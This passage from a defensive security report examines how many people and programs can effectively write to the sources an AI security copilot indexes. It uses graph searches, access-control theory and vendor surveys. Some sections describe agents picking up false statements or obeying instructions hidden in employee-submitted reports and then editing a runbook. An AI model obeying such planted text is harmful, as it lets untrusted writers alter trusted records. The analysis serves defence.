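Another control stops agents from reading chosen content, which can reduce the number of people who influence what agents write. For example, an agent that can't read the public help desk queue can't pick up a false statement from it. The control doesn't block writing in general, and Atlassian says an agent may still be able to create a Confluence space. It also covers OAuth connections but not API tokens. Companies with Guard Standard can also block agents from reading other organisations' Atlassian sites, so that people writing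 there can't influence the agents through those sites.

### Are the user's own rights enough of a limit?

The UK's environment department, Defra, argues for relying on the user's rights. Its staff guidance, *Atlassian Rovo (Remote) MCP Server*, explains that an agent has no administrator access of its own and can see or change only what its user already could. On this view, agents don't increase the number of people who can write to a source. If all six editors of a runbook start using agents, the runbook still has six editors, and if one of them loses access, that editor's agent does too.

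Limiting an agent to its user's rights restricts where it can write. This is an advantage over application permissions, and it may be all the protection needed when an employee dictates a page and checks the result. But someone other than the user can still supply the text the agent writes.

In the invented company, six people can edit the incident runbook, and all 900 employees can add to the log of suspicious emails through a form. One of the six, a senior analyst, asks an agent to update the runbook with lessons from this week's reports. The agent reads the log and edits the runbook, both of which the analyst is allowed to do. If the agent relies on a false report, or follows an instruction hidden in one as in the Cato demonstration, the employee who filled in the form has changed the runbook. The number of people who could change the runbook has risen from 6 to 900, although the permissions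 list is the same. Biba's strict integrity rules would have prevented this change.

An analyst might also have copied the same false report by hand, since people do make such mistakes. But an analyst is unlikely to obey an email that tells its reader to delete a step from the runbook, whereas a language model might. An agent can also use rights that its user has forgotten about. Someone with edit access to 70 Confluence spaces may only ever write in three of them, but an agent with that person's rights can write in all 70.

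The risk depends largely on whether a person checks each change. Atlassian's server separates calls that read, write and destroy data so that an AI tool can prompt the user for confirmation before the riskier ones. But someone who has already approved many harmless edits may not read the next one closely, and when an agent runs overnight on a service account's token, nobody is there to confirm its changes.

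## Computing the full set of effective writers

Most routes into a copilot's sources are chains of access. For example, a developer may be able to read the password to a service account that can edit a wiki page. Each link is usually recorded somewhere, and an organisation can join the links into a single graph and have a short program follow them. The program runs quickly, so most of the work is collecting the links.

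### Drawing the graph

The graph has a node for each person, group, service account, credential, automation, AI agent and document. A ticket, a wiki page and a passage in the index all count as documents. An arrow from a to b means that a can change what b contains or does. There are three kinds:

- A *write* arrow runs from a principal to a document it can add to or alter.
- A *control* arrow runs to a group, credential, account or automation from anyone who can use it or change it. Group members have a control arrow to their group, and so do the people who can add members.
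- A *feed* arrow runs from one document to another if software copies text between them.

The effective writers of a document d, written W(d) earlier, are the principals from which some chain of arrows leads to d.

Feed arrows join two documents, rather than a document and the account that copies it. For example, a script might copy ticket summaries into a wiki page using an account that can also manage the wiki's groups. Someone who writes a ticket can influence that page but can't add anyone to a group. If the arrow ran from the ticket to the script's account, the search would wrongly list the ticket's writer as able to do everything the account can.

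AI agents are an exception because they may follow instructions in the text they read, as in the Cato demonstration. If an agent can act without a person's confirmation, it is safer to draw an arrow to the agent from every document it reads.

### Following the arrows backwards

The search starts at a document and finds what can change it, then what can change each of those things, and so on until it finds nothing new.

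```
function EFFECTIVE_WRITERS(start):       # start is a set of indexed documents
    seen  = copy of start
    queue = copy of start
    while queue is not empty:
        b = remove one node from queue
        for each arrow a -> b:           # a can write to, control or feed b
            if a is not in seen:
                next_step[a] = b         # remember the route
                add a to seen
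                add a to queue
    return every person, service account and application in seen
```

The `seen` list stops the program from counting anyone twice and from looping forever when two groups contain each other or two scripts copy from each other. The result leaves out groups because their members are already in it. With `next_step`, an auditor can print the route from any name in the result to a document, which helps when a manager asks why someone in accounts is included.

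The starting set depends on the question. Starting from a single document gives W(d). Starting from all the documents that an analyst u can read gives E(u), the people who can influence the copilot's answers to that analyst. Starting from all indexed documents gives the write surface. In each case, the search should start from the indexed copy rather than the original page, so that it also finds the people who control the connector.

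The program handles each node and each arrow at most once, so a graph with n nodes and m arrows takes time proportional to n + m. With 50,000 nodes and two million arrows, that is about two million steps, or a few seconds on a laptop. Finding the writers for each of k documents separately could take k times as long. But documents with the same incoming arrows have the same writers, so 40,000 pages with 300 distinct sets of permissions and feeds need only 300 searches.

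### Collecting the data

| Arrow | What to collect |
|---|---|
| User or group → document | Permissions on each site, space, drive and project, with restrictions and sharing links on single items |
| Member → group | Membership lists from the company directory and from each platform, including groups inside groups |
| Administrator → document or group | Who can change permissions or add members |
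| Person → credential → account | Who can read each password, key or token, and who can issue a new one |
| Code editor → automation | Who can change each script, playbook and connector |
| Document → document | What each connector, script, import and synchronisation reads, and where it writes |
| Document → AI agent | What each agent can read, and whether a person confirms its changes |
| Outsider → document | Settings for portals, incoming email and account creation |

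Most platforms can supply the data for the first three rows, although a default such as Confluence's access group for new spaces can make a single entry cover the whole company. The document-to-document row is harder to fill in because a permissions export may show that a script's account can edit the wiki, but not that the script copies its text from tickets. Somebody has to read the script or ask the person who wrote it to find that out.

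Some arrows also cross from one platform to another, so neither platform's records show the whole route. SpecterOps' *Attack Paths Don't Stop at Identity Providers* (2026) gives the example of Cynthia, an engineer who needs access to many code repositories on GitHub. She signs in through Okta, a login service that takes her identity from Microsoft's Active Directory, where the Domain Users group has a path to her account. An intruder who takes over any ordinary user's account could therefore reach the repositories and a key to the security team's monitoring system, while GitHub's records would show only an engineer with the access her job requires.

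SpecterOps sells BloodHound, a tool for mapping such routes, and calls the pattern common without giving a count. The example is still a good reason to join the data before searching it. BloodHound can now take in relationships from any platform, repository or application, so a company that already uses it might not need to build a graph from scratch. For Okta, SpecterOps describes modelling accounts, groups, applications and the links between login systems. A company would probably have to add its own arrows for copied text.

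### A runbook wiki with 12 editors

At a hypothetical company, the runbook wiki has 12 named editors. The wiki's settings give edit rights to a group that contains those 12 people and several other groups. Expanding all the nested groups shows that 340 people can edit the wiki, including the 12.

Five administrators outside the group can change any page. Three service accounts, also outside it, let scripts edit the wiki. The company keeps the credentials for these accounts as secrets in a GitHub repository. GitHub warns that anyone with write access to a repository can read all the secrets configured in it. Twenty developers have write access, and five of them are already in the group.

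| Found by the search | New writers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Named editors | 12 | 12 |
| Other members of the nested group | 328 | 340 |
| Administrators outside the group | 5 | 345 |
| Service accounts | 3 | 348 |
| Developers outside the group who can read the credentials | 15 | 363 |

The wiki has 363 effective writers, about 30 times the number of named editors. The lists have 380 entries in total, but 12 editors and five developers each appear on two lists.

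An auditor who expanded every group in the wiki's own settings could find 348 of the people who can edit it. The other 15 don't appear in those settings, and nobody ever decided that they should be able to edit the wiki. They can because one person gave them access to a code repository and another stored the wiki's credentials there.

The company also has a ticket portal that accepts email from anyone. Whenever a ticket closes, one of the three accounts copies the ticket's title and summary to a wiki page called "Recent incidents". This adds a feed arrow from the tickets to that page. The search follows that arrow back to the portal and reaches a node representing anyone with an email address.

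A head count no longer means much for the "Recent incidents" page, because outsiders can add text to it. The other pages still have 363 effective writers. Outsiders can add text only in the script's format, while the 363 can rewrite anything, so it is worth recording what kind of change each route allows as well as who can use it.

The count of 363 also depends on where the company stopped collecting data. It leaves out people who can reset an editor's password, and it covers the wiki but not the connector that copies the wiki into the index. Adding more arrows could only raise the total.

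### Authority and information

The person who emails the portal never gets permission on the wiki. In their access-control paper *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, Bishop and Snyder (1979) distinguished two ways a user can obtain information they initially had no right to. In a *de jure* transfer, the user acquires the authority to read it, while in a *de facto* transfer the user gets the information itself, usually as a copy and with other people's help, and may never be able to get the authority.

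They built on the take-grant model, which also represents a system as a graph. Its nodes are subjects, which can act, and objects, which can't. A person or a running program is a subject, and a file is an object. Each arrow carries one or more rights, such as read, write, take and grant.

Bishop's *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System* sets out the de jure rules, which change who has which rights. A subject with the take right over a node can acquire any right that node has, and a subject with the grant right over a node can give it any right the subject has. Subjects can also create new nodes and remove rights. A developer who can read a service account's password has something very like the take right over that account.

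The four de facto rules leave everyone's rights unchanged. They show where information can flow under the rights that already exist. In each rule, information can flow from z to x through y:

| Rule | When it applies | Example with a copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Post | x can read y, and z can write to y | The copilot (x) reads a page (y) that someone else (z) writes |
| Pass | y can read z and write to x | A connector (y) reads a ticket (z) and writes it to the index (x) |
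| Spy | x can read y, and y can read z | An analyst (x) reads the output of the copilot (y), which reads the index (z) |
| Find | z can write to y, and y can write to x | A customer (z) sends a message to a script (y), which writes it to a wiki page (x) |

Some of the parties have to be subjects. In pass, only y acts, so the ticket and the index can both be passive. In post, the reader and the writer are both active, and the page between them is passive.

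The rules also work on flows that earlier steps have established, so they can trace a whole chain. Say that a customer writes a ticket, a connector copies it into the index, the copilot reads the index and an analyst reads the answer:

1. By post, information can flow from the customer to the connector, through the ticket.
2. By post, it can flow from the connector to the copilot, through the index.
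3. By spy, it can flow from the customer to the copilot, through the connector.
4. By spy, it can flow from the customer to the analyst, through the copilot.

The customer gains no rights over anything along the way. Bishop gives a similar case, in which one party can learn a file's contents but can never obtain the right to read it. A permissions review covers de jure authority, so it can be completely accurate and still miss the customer.

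The model describes who can learn what, but the same paths also show who can influence what, which is the risk to a copilot. As Bishop points out, if x can write to y, then y can in effect read x, because x can write whatever y wants to see. The same path lets x mislead y.

Bishop proves that a program can decide, in time proportional to the size of the graph, whether a right can spread from one node to another. The same is true for information, even when rights can change along the way. Both results hold even if subjects can create any number of new nodes. The program checks whether the graph contains a path with an allowed sequence of labels. When rights are fixed, for instance, two passive objects can't be next to each other on the path, because neither can pass anything to the other. With two wiki pages, a person or a script has to copy the text across.

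These results assume that all the subjects cooperate and that every possible transfer has happened. In a company, anyone whose mail an editor reads would then count as a writer, since the editor could paste that mail into the wiki. Nearly every page would have the whole world as its writers, which is true in a sense but doesn't help an auditor. The search described above therefore follows text that software copies and ignores text that people copy. It misses some cases where people copy text they shouldn't, but the distinction is justified because a person can decide not to copy something, whereas a script copies whatever it is given.

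### A question with no general algorithm

Permissions change, so a company might also want to know whether anyone could ever gain the right to edit the runbooks. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proved that no algorithm can answer this kind of question for every system.

Their model is a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. Each of the system's commands checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give a friend the right to read it. A starting table is unsafe for a right if some series of commands can put that right in a cell that didn't have it.

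The proof uses such a table to simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell and, if the machine is at that cell, the machine's state. Each command carries out one move, and when the machine needs more tape, a command creates a new subject.

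The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can predict whether every machine will reach its final state, so no algorithm can decide safety for every system of permissions. Harrison and colleagues add that there is even a single fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can decide safety for all starting tables.

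Banning the creation of new subjects and objects makes the question decidable, but answering it may still be impractical. It is then as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long that takes. An algorithm also exists for systems in which each command makes only one change, though Harrison and colleagues call such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in a proof of how hard this last case is. The proof relied on the incorrect assumption that these systems could be treated as if rights only accumulate.

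A company can still find its effective writers, because the search uses the graph as it stands today and doesn't try every possible series of future changes. To account for the most obvious changes, the search adds an arrow to a page from anyone who can alter its permissions, since they could give themselves edit rights at any time. It doesn't count people they might later give access to, because an administrator would have to grant that access first, and the administrator is already on the list.

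Harrison and colleagues also noticed that a safety test gives a trivial answer if it includes people who can obviously pass on a right. They suggest deleting trusted subjects from the table before running the test. An auditor has a similar problem, since every search will turn up the same five administrators. But deleting them from the graph would also hide anyone who can reach the wiki only by taking over an administrator's account. If stolen accounts are a concern, it is better to search the full graph and remove the trusted names from the results.

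### What researchers found in operating systems

Researchers have worked on much the same problem in operating systems since at least 2003, computing which less trusted programs could have changed a file that a trusted program reads.

**Gokyo.** *Analyzing Integrity Protection in the SELinux Example Policy* (Jaeger, Sailer and Zhang, 2003) studies a set of rules for SELinux, a part of Linux that controls what each type of program may do. The example policy was meant as a starting point for administrators, but it was too large to check by hand. The chapter *Analysis Implementation* reports more than 700 types and attributes, 40,000 permissions and 100,000 links between them. A medium-sized company's graph is probably of the same order of magnitude.

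Gokyo, the team's tool, stores the policy as a graph and divides the programs into a trusted group and everyone else. It reports a conflict wherever an outside program can write something that a trusted program can read, and prints the chain of rules responsible, with line numbers, much as `next_step` does in the search above. A person then decides whether to trust the outside program, remove it, clean the data or change the rule. Conflicts are independent, so resolving one never undoes the resolution of another, and people can work through them in small batches. Jaeger and colleagues proposed a trusted group of 30 program types, though some checks on the data those programs accept remained to be done.

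Gokyo analyzes the policy as written. The chapter *Gokyo Policy Analysis Tool* says that safety also requires separate limits on what administrators do, since an administrator could assign any permission to any type of program.

**CW-Lite.** Shankar, Jaeger and Sailer, in *Toward Automated Information-Flow Integrity Verification for Security-Critical Applications*, give a formula for the writers one step away from a program s:

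F = {s′ : s′ can modify some object o that s can read}

Removing the trusted programs from F leaves the ones that need attention. Shankar and colleagues applied this to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers. They found that 200 untrusted types of program could write to one object that OpenSSH's privileged parts could read. The fix was easy in this case because the privileged parts didn't need to read the object, so the researchers could remove that permission.

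They also describe indirect writers, such as a user who can't edit OpenSSH's settings file but may be able to run a scheduled job that does. A company that only wants to know whether any such chain exists can check single steps, because a chain that starts with something untrusted and ends with something trusted must cross from one to the other at some step. In the wiki example, the step from the ticket to the "Recent incidents" page is a crossing. To get the full list of writers, the company has to follow the chains to their ends.

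CW-Lite is a set of rules that lets a trusted program accept untrusted input if the developer has marked where the program checks that input. For a copilot, the nearest equivalent to this check is a person who approves text before it goes into a source. Shankar and colleagues state that their method confirms that a check is present, not that it works. An approval step likewise looks the same in the graph whether the reviewer is careful or approves everything.

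Most of these methods need someone to specify which programs are trusted. *Integrity Walls* (Vijayakumar, Schiffman and Jaeger, 2012) instead works out a separate set of adversaries for each program. A program must trust anything that can change its code or the operating system's kernel, and everything else is a possible adversary. By the same reasoning, a copilot's users must trust anyone who can change its software, so the people worth examining are those who can change only its sources.

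Vijayakumar and colleagues then monitored running programs to find where each one used something an adversary could alter. They covered all the programs in a 2010 desktop version of Ubuntu Linux. They found previously unknown vulnerabilities in a web browser and in a startup script that had been available since 2006. A company could similarly check its copilot's logs to see which of the documents with many writers the copilot retrieves.

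*PolyScope* (Lee, Enck and colleagues, 2020) takes into account that Android apps can change some permissions themselves. A hostile app may persuade the user to grant it more access. It may also open one of its own folders to a more privileged program and lure that program into using a file there. An employee who shares a misleading file with an analyst does much the same thing.

These changes made a large difference to the results. The figures below count pairs made up of a program and something it can use:

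| | Pixel 3a, Android 9 | Galaxy S8, Android 9 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs the rules allow | 156,315 | 259,992 |
| An adversary can modify the object under current permissions | 69 | 628 |
| Same, after adversaries change the permissions they can | 1,139 | 4,377 |
| An attack is technically possible | 927 | 3,736 |

On the Pixel, counting only current permissions would have missed about 94 per cent of the cases in the third row. The increase was smaller on other phones, and the method assumes users agree to every permission an app asks for, so the third row is close to a worst case. Even so, it is a good reason for a company's graph to include people who can change permissions as well as those who have edit rights today.

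This calculation involves predicting how permissions will change. Lee and colleagues explain that they don't have to solve the general problem, so the work of Harrison and colleagues doesn't rule the calculation out. Android has a second set of rules that apps can't change, and opening a folder to another program is useful only where those rules also allow access. This leaves a finite number of folders to check.

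A later version of the tool shows why it helps to count adversaries as well as possible attacks. *PolyScope* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined Scoped Storage, an Android feature that limits apps' access to one another's files. Scoped Storage cut the number of possible attacks on shared storage by 54 to 71 per cent. The researchers calculated that if every app complied with it, the number of possible attacks would fall by only another 12 to 28 per cent, but the number of untrusted parties able to attempt one would fall by more than 65 per cent on phones from manufacturers other than Google. A company can test a proposed change in the same way, by deleting an arrow from its graph and running the search again.

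### What the graph misses

The search finds every writer in the graph, but the graph may not match the access people actually have at the company. The most serious gaps are arrows nobody has recorded. Two colleagues may share a password, or an engineer may run a script from a laptop under a personal account. Software flaws, such as the one in MISP described earlier, add arrows that no permissions list shows. One missing arrow can hide hundreds of writers if it leads to a large group or an open portal.

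The graph is also a snapshot, so it leaves out people who have lost their access, even if their text is still in the index. To find them, the company would have to keep old versions of the graph or check each document's edit history. A temporary grant that begins and ends between two snapshots won't appear in either snapshot.

Other simplifications make the list too long. The search treats each arrow as sufficient, so if one person has to propose an edit and another has to approve it, both appear as writers although neither can publish alone. A plain feed arrow also doesn't show when a script copies only a ticket's number and closing date, which give an outsider very little room to mislead anyone. More detailed arrows can fix both problems, but they make the graph harder to maintain.

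The list also doesn't show how likely anyone is to use their access. Any of the 12 editors can change a runbook in a minute during normal work, but any of the 15 developers would have to find a credential, work out what it gives access to and use it without permission. The length of the route is a rough but unreliable guide, because a stranger's email reaches the wiki in two steps, while a developer's route through the repository is longer.

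Finally, someone who can write to a document may still be unable to change an answer. Between 14 and 21 per cent of the cases that PolyScope found after permission changes couldn't lead to an attack, because other settings on the phone blocked them. For the rest, the researchers still had to test whether a program would ever use the file. With a copilot, the graph also doesn't show how high a planted passage would rank in a search.

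## How large the write surface usually is

Nobody appears to have published a count of the people and programs that can edit the sources behind a security copilot or a comparable office assistant. A company that runs this search on its own graph therefore has no published figure to compare its result with.

Researchers who study poisoned documents mostly assume the attacker has write access. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), the attacker may add one document for each question they want the system to answer wrongly, but the study doesn't examine whether a real deployment would allow this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists insiders, customers who use a ticket system and attackers who get into a shared drive, but gives no numbers. The numbers can't be read from the index either, because retrieval libraries such as FAISS don't record who may write to a document (*TriShieldRAG*,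 2026).

The remaining evidence is indirect, and most of it comes from companies that sell security products. The figures cover different parts of the write surface, so adding them up would not give a total.

### The few cases that count editors

The US General Services Administration (GSA) manages buildings and technology for much of the federal government. The Washington Post (2025) reported that GSA employees had accidentally shared 15 Google Drive files with the agency's entire staff, more than 11,200 people. At least 10 of the files let everyone edit them. Some had been open since 2021, although an official said the agency regularly scanned its drives for such mistakes.

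Contractors could open the files too, according to the GSA Office of Inspector General's *Sensitive Information Exposed in GSA's Google Drive* (2025), so the number of possible editors may have been higher. The auditors were looking for sensitive material, and the two-thirds figure comes from only 15 files, so it can't be used to estimate the share on other drives. But the case shows that a document can have over 11,000 effective writers for years without anyone intending it. The Post doesn't report that any of them changed a file.

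*A distributed file system for a wide-area high performance computing infrastructure* (2010) found almost no sharing on a research cluster in Texas where new folders were private by default. Of the 1,964 users whose folders were checked, only one had given a group permission to read and write. Scientists' working folders are a poor proxy for a company wiki, and the users may have shared files elsewhere. Still, few people seem to share folders that start out private. At GSA, a few employees who did were enough to give the whole agency edit access.

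Two security vendors give some information about rights beyond reading. Lepide's *The State of Identity and Data Security 2026* (2026) covers 10 organisations that had asked the company for a risk assessment. Lepide often found Full Control, which includes the right to edit, on stores of sensitive files, but it doesn't say how many people had it. It also found that up to 83 per cent of privileged accounts got their administrative rights through groups inside other groups, though the average was presumably lower.

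The other vendor is Varonis, whose product finds and closes excessive access. Its *State of Data Security Report* (2025) estimates that a company with 1,000 employees typically has 110 Salesforce users, or 11 per cent of the workforce, who can grant permissions and customise applications. Salesforce holds customer records, so the figure matters directly only to a copilot that indexes them, but it is one of the few published counts of people who can widen access for others.

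### What surveys of oversharing can show

Most permission surveys count files that too many people can open. Varonis analysed nearly 10 billion files and other items at 1,000 organisations and found that the average organisation had more than 25,000 sensitive folders open to all employees. Varonis doesn't explain how it chose the organisations.

Concentric AI's *Data Risk Report* (2025) uses data from January to June 2025 on the company's own customers in six industries. On average, 57 per cent of the records these customers had shared with their whole organisation contained sensitive information. Concentric AI left out values below 1,000, assuming that those customers had already fixed the problem, so its average counts are probably too high. The company also sells a product for finding such files.

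Neither survey separates editors from readers. What they say about editing depends on how the two rights are related. On SharePoint, anyone who can edit a file can also read it. If R is the number of folders that the whole organisation can read and W the number it can edit, then

0 ≤ W ≤ R.

The survey therefore gives only an upper limit on how many folders everyone can edit. An organisation with 25,000 folders that everyone can read could have anywhere from none to 25,000 that everyone can edit.

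In an earlier Varonis study of 785 companies, 22 per cent of folders were open to every employee, according to Security Magazine's *More than 1,000 Files Overexposed by Companies* (2019). That figure is an upper limit on the share of those folders that every employee could edit. It may not hold for companies today, because the sample may not have been typical and access may have changed.

Even the ceiling leaves out writers who can't read the source. A survey that counts only sensitive files also misses others that a copilot uses. In Concentric AI's data, 43 per cent of the records shared with the whole organisation were not sensitive. An on-call rota may contain nothing confidential, but a false entry in it could still send an urgent call to the wrong person.

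### Why machine-account ratios differ

Several vendors publish the ratio of machine identities to human ones. A *machine identity* can be a service account, but most vendors also count the keys, tokens and certificates that software uses to sign in.

Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) reports an average of 109 to 1, the highest among recent surveys with a full account of their method. Veza, which sells access-management software, reports only 17 to 1. Two more figures, from the security companies CyberArk and Entro, deserve less weight because they come secondhand from AlgeriaTech's *The Credential Explosion No One Planned For*. The last column applies each ratio to the invented company with 900 employees.

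| Publisher | Machine identities per person | Basis | At 900 employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veza | 17 | Data from large companies' systems | 15,300 |
| CyberArk | 82 | Survey of 2,600 decision-makers | 73,800 |
| Palo Alto Networks | 109 | Survey of 2,930 decision-makers | 98,100 |
| Entro | 144 | The company's own measurement | 129,600 |

ManageEngine, another vendor, found higher ratios, which commonly exceed 100 to 1 and approach 500 to 1 in some sectors, according to CIO Influence.

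AI agents account for much of the gap between the first and third rows. Palo Alto Networks counts 109 machine identities per person, of which 79 are agents and 30 are not. Veza says it counts service accounts, keys, tokens and certificates, but doesn't mention agents. Without the agents, the two figures are 30 and 17, and different samples could explain the remaining difference.

Veza analysed records of accounts and permissions, so it could miss systems that its customers hadn't connected. Palo Alto Networks relied on answers given to a survey firm in March and April 2026, and about 86 per cent of the respondents were executives or senior managers, who may not know what access accounts have. In the same survey, 54 per cent of top executives believed that their organisation was completely effective at continuously limiting each account to the access it needs, but 61 per cent of the practitioners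 doing the work disagreed. 84 per cent of all respondents thought their organisation could at least moderately improve its awareness of what connectors and service accounts can do.

Vendors may also count the same program several times. A vendor could count a script with one service account, two tokens and a certificate as one machine identity or four, but the script is only one principal on the write surface.

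None of these ratios shows how many machine accounts can edit a given source. According to Palo Alto Networks, 40 per cent of machine identities have access to organisational data, but the data can be anything from patient records to industrial systems, and the figure doesn't separate read access from write access. At the 900-employee company, 40 per cent would be about 39,000 of the 98,100 identities. In the earlier example, three service accounts could edit the runbook wiki.

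Averages are especially misleading here because permissions are concentrated in a few accounts. Veza found that 0.01 per cent of machine identities held 80 per cent of all cloud permissions. If wikis and ticket queues are similar, a company should look for the few very powerful accounts before it worries about the tens of thousands of others.

### Connected applications

Academic research on connected applications gives a much smaller ratio. Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Permissions*, studied apps that work with Microsoft 365, including those at their own university in Turin. In May 2025, the university's tenant had more than 35,000 users and 285 connected apps, or about one app for every 120 users. This figure counts each app once and leaves out most other kinds of machine identity, so it isn't comparable with the ratios above.

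The researchers don't report how many of the 285 apps could write, and many apps ask only to read a user's profile. But a single app can have very wide access. Mindomo, a mind-mapping app, requests the Files.ReadWrite.All permission to store its maps, but Longo and colleagues explain that this permission also covers all files across the organisation.

The study also compared 1,069 apps with others that serve a similar purpose and flagged 139 of them, or 13 per cent, as having unusual permissions. That isn't the share with write access, since some of the 139 had asked for unusually little access. The study looked at what the apps could do but didn't observe what they did.

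Varonis gives a larger figure for businesses, an average of 800 unverified apps per organisation, and considers 200 of them high-risk. It doesn't say how many can edit anything. An organisation can find out by checking every connected app for permissions that allow writing. For apps with Sites.Selected, it also has to check their roles on each site.

### Three ways to measure one organisation

A company could measure its write surface in at least three reasonable ways. It could count the principals that can write today, the principals that wrote in the past year, or the documents that the whole organisation can edit.

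Suppose the security team at the 900-employee company has a SharePoint site with 400 documents and six editors. Three years ago, someone gave all employees edit access to a folder of 20 documents. Last year, five of the editors and four other employees changed something on the site. Leaving aside administrators and software, the answers are:

| Measure | Today | After removing the folder's company-wide access |
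|---|---|---|
| Principals able to write | 900 | 6 |
| Principals that wrote in the past year | 9 | 9 |
| Documents the whole organisation can edit | 20 of 400 | 0 of 400 |

Both figures are correct, but a manager may think the site is wide open after hearing "900" and nearly closed after hearing "5 per cent of documents". The middle row doesn't change because the text those nine people wrote is still there, although four of them can no longer edit it.

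The graph search gives the number of **principals able to write**. Without a graph, a company can start with the permissions on each indexed site and keep only the entries that allow editing. For SharePoint, Northwestern University has a guide to producing such a list for a single site. According to the guide, people who left long ago still appear, even though the university has removed their access, and central administrators may also have access. An auditor would have to remove the people who left and make sure the administrators are included.

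The number of **principals that wrote** to the sources in the past 12 months comes from version histories, page histories, and the names of people who raised or commented on tickets. Someone has to collect the names from each source and remove duplicates. The count will be too low if an editor has deleted old versions, and a service account will appear as one writer however many people used it.

Many more accounts can probably write to the indexed sources than actually do. In Veza's data, 38 per cent of all accounts were dormant. Varonis found "ghost users", still-enabled accounts of former staff or contractors, at 88 per cent of organisations, with an average of 15,000 each. Any of these accounts with edit access can write to the sources, but it would not count as an active writer until an intruder used it.

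Microsoft's SharePoint Advanced Management includes reports that help identify SharePoint and OneDrive documents the whole organisation can edit. None of the report descriptions lists a count of these documents, so an administrator has to work it out.

### Using Microsoft's SharePoint reports

Measuring the write surface starts with a snapshot of permissions on every site, which Microsoft's *Get your organization's site permissions baseline with the snapshot report* describes. The first snapshot takes up to five days. After that, an administrator can run one every 30 days and get results within 24 hours, based on data up to 48 hours old.

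The most prominent number, the total of users with permission on a site, is a poor measure of how many people can write to it. The total expands all groups and removes duplicates, but it includes people who can only read. It can also be far too low, because giving access to "Everyone except external users" doesn't automatically increase it. Microsoft treats that access as potential exposure until people open the content. A Public site with six listed members could therefore show a total close to six even though all 900 employees can edit it.

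This also affects which sites an administrator sees. The version on screen shows the 100 sites with the most users, and the Public site with six listed members might not be among them. It is safer to download the full file, which covers up to a million sites, and take these steps:

1. Keep the sites that the copilot indexes.
2. Pick out those where the count of permissions for "Everyone except external users" or "Everyone" is above zero.
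3. Run Microsoft's newer item-level report to find the individual files open to either group.
4. Check whether each permission allows editing. Microsoft's announcement of the item-level report mentions no split between reading and editing, and Microsoft notes elsewhere that the broad group can be among a site's owners, members or visitors.
5. Add the files that have an editing link for people in the organisation. The snapshot counts these links for each site, but a link is separate from a permission for the group.

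The count in step 2 is the number of permissions, which can be very different from the number of documents. On a site with 4,000 files, one permission at the top covers every file that inherits it. If 200 files have their own permissions, about 3,800 are open to the group, and the other 200 need a separate check.

Another Microsoft report covers only the past 28 days of sharing, according to Microsoft's *Monitor 'Everyone except external users' (EEEU) sharing with the EEEU activity report*. It would miss a folder that someone opened to the group three years ago. ShareGate, another vendor, says its assessment checks only whether the group has access to the whole site, so it won't report a library or document shared with the group separately.

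### A likely range for each type of source

No survey has counted writers, so these rough estimates for the 900-employee company are based on how the platforms work and on the few cases above. The low figures for wikis and drives assume about six editors, a few administrators, a few scripts, and the people who can use the scripts' credentials.

| Source | Likely number of effective writers | Confidence |
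|---|---|---|
| Wiki, team site or knowledge base | 15 to 900 | High that both extremes occur, low on where most companies fall |
| Shared drive | 10 to 900, plus any outside guests | High for the top of the range because of the GSA case, low for the typical figure |
| Ticket queue for employees only | About 900 | High, once someone has checked the settings |
| Ticket queue that accepts outside email | Anyone with an email address | High, once someone has checked the settings |
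| Threat-sharing community | A few dozen outsiders in a small one, over 950 in a large one | Moderate for large communities, low for small ones |
| Open threat feed | At least one outsider for each contributor the company follows, often more | Low |
| Commercial threat feed | Unknown | None, because vendors' staffing and sources are not public |

The range for wikis is wide because one setting can move a site from one end to the other. The invented example with 12 named editors and 363 effective writers falls in the middle, but it only illustrates the method and isn't evidence of what is typical. The figure for a large threat-sharing community is the minimum given earlier for CIRCL's largest community.

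A copilot has at least as many possible writers as the source that the most people can write to. If a company with 900 employees indexes a ticket queue where any of them can report a problem, its copilot has at least 900 writers, even if the company has closed all its wikis and drives. Most security teams want reports from all staff, so the entire workforce is a reasonable first guess for any copilot that reads their tickets. If the queue also accepts email from outside the company, a separate count for each source is more informative than a total.

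## Choosing what to index and which write access to remove

Once a company knows who can write to each source, it can leave a source out of the copilot's index or remove some people's write access. Leaving a source out is quicker, but analysts then lose whatever was useful in it.

### Rating a source by its least trusted writer

The low-water-mark rule gives a source the trust level of its least trusted writer. Biba's original rule lowers only the reader's level, but the audit version described by Purdue University also lowers a file's level to that of any less trusted person who changes it.

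If t(w) is the trust level of a writer w, and W(s) the set of effective writers of a source s, then the level of the source is

t(s) = min t(w), over all w ∈ W(s).

Suppose the company whose runbook wiki has 363 writers uses four trust levels. The 12 named editors and the system administrators are at level 3, other employees at level 2, people at outside organisations the company has vetted at level 1, and everyone else at level 0. A program takes the level of the least trusted person who controls it.

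| Source | Least trusted writer | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Runbook wiki, "Recent incidents" page | Anyone with an email address, through the script that copies tickets | 0 |
| Runbook wiki, all other pages | An employee in the nested group | 2 |
| Ticket queue that accepts outside email | Anyone with an email address | 0 |
| Threat feed from a vetted community | Somebody at another member organisation | 1 |

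One page would bring a single rating for the whole wiki down to 0, so pages with different writers are worth rating separately. An open threat feed would normally get 0 as well, because the company hasn't vetted its contributors.

Under the rule, a source's level doesn't depend on how many people can write to it. A source with one outside writer gets the same level as a source with a million, and removing write access to the wiki from 300 employees doesn't change its level if one other employee can still edit it. A company therefore needs to know the number of writers as well as the level.

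The same rule covers text that software derives from a source. A summary of a low-integrity email is also low-integrity, as *SPA* points out. *ClawMMU* (2026), a design for the memory of AI agents, assigns the lowest authority among the inputs to anything an agent derives from them. By this reasoning, an answer that draws on four runbook passages and one ticket is at level 0. If an agent saves that answer to the runbook, the page drops to 0, and so does every later answer that uses the page.

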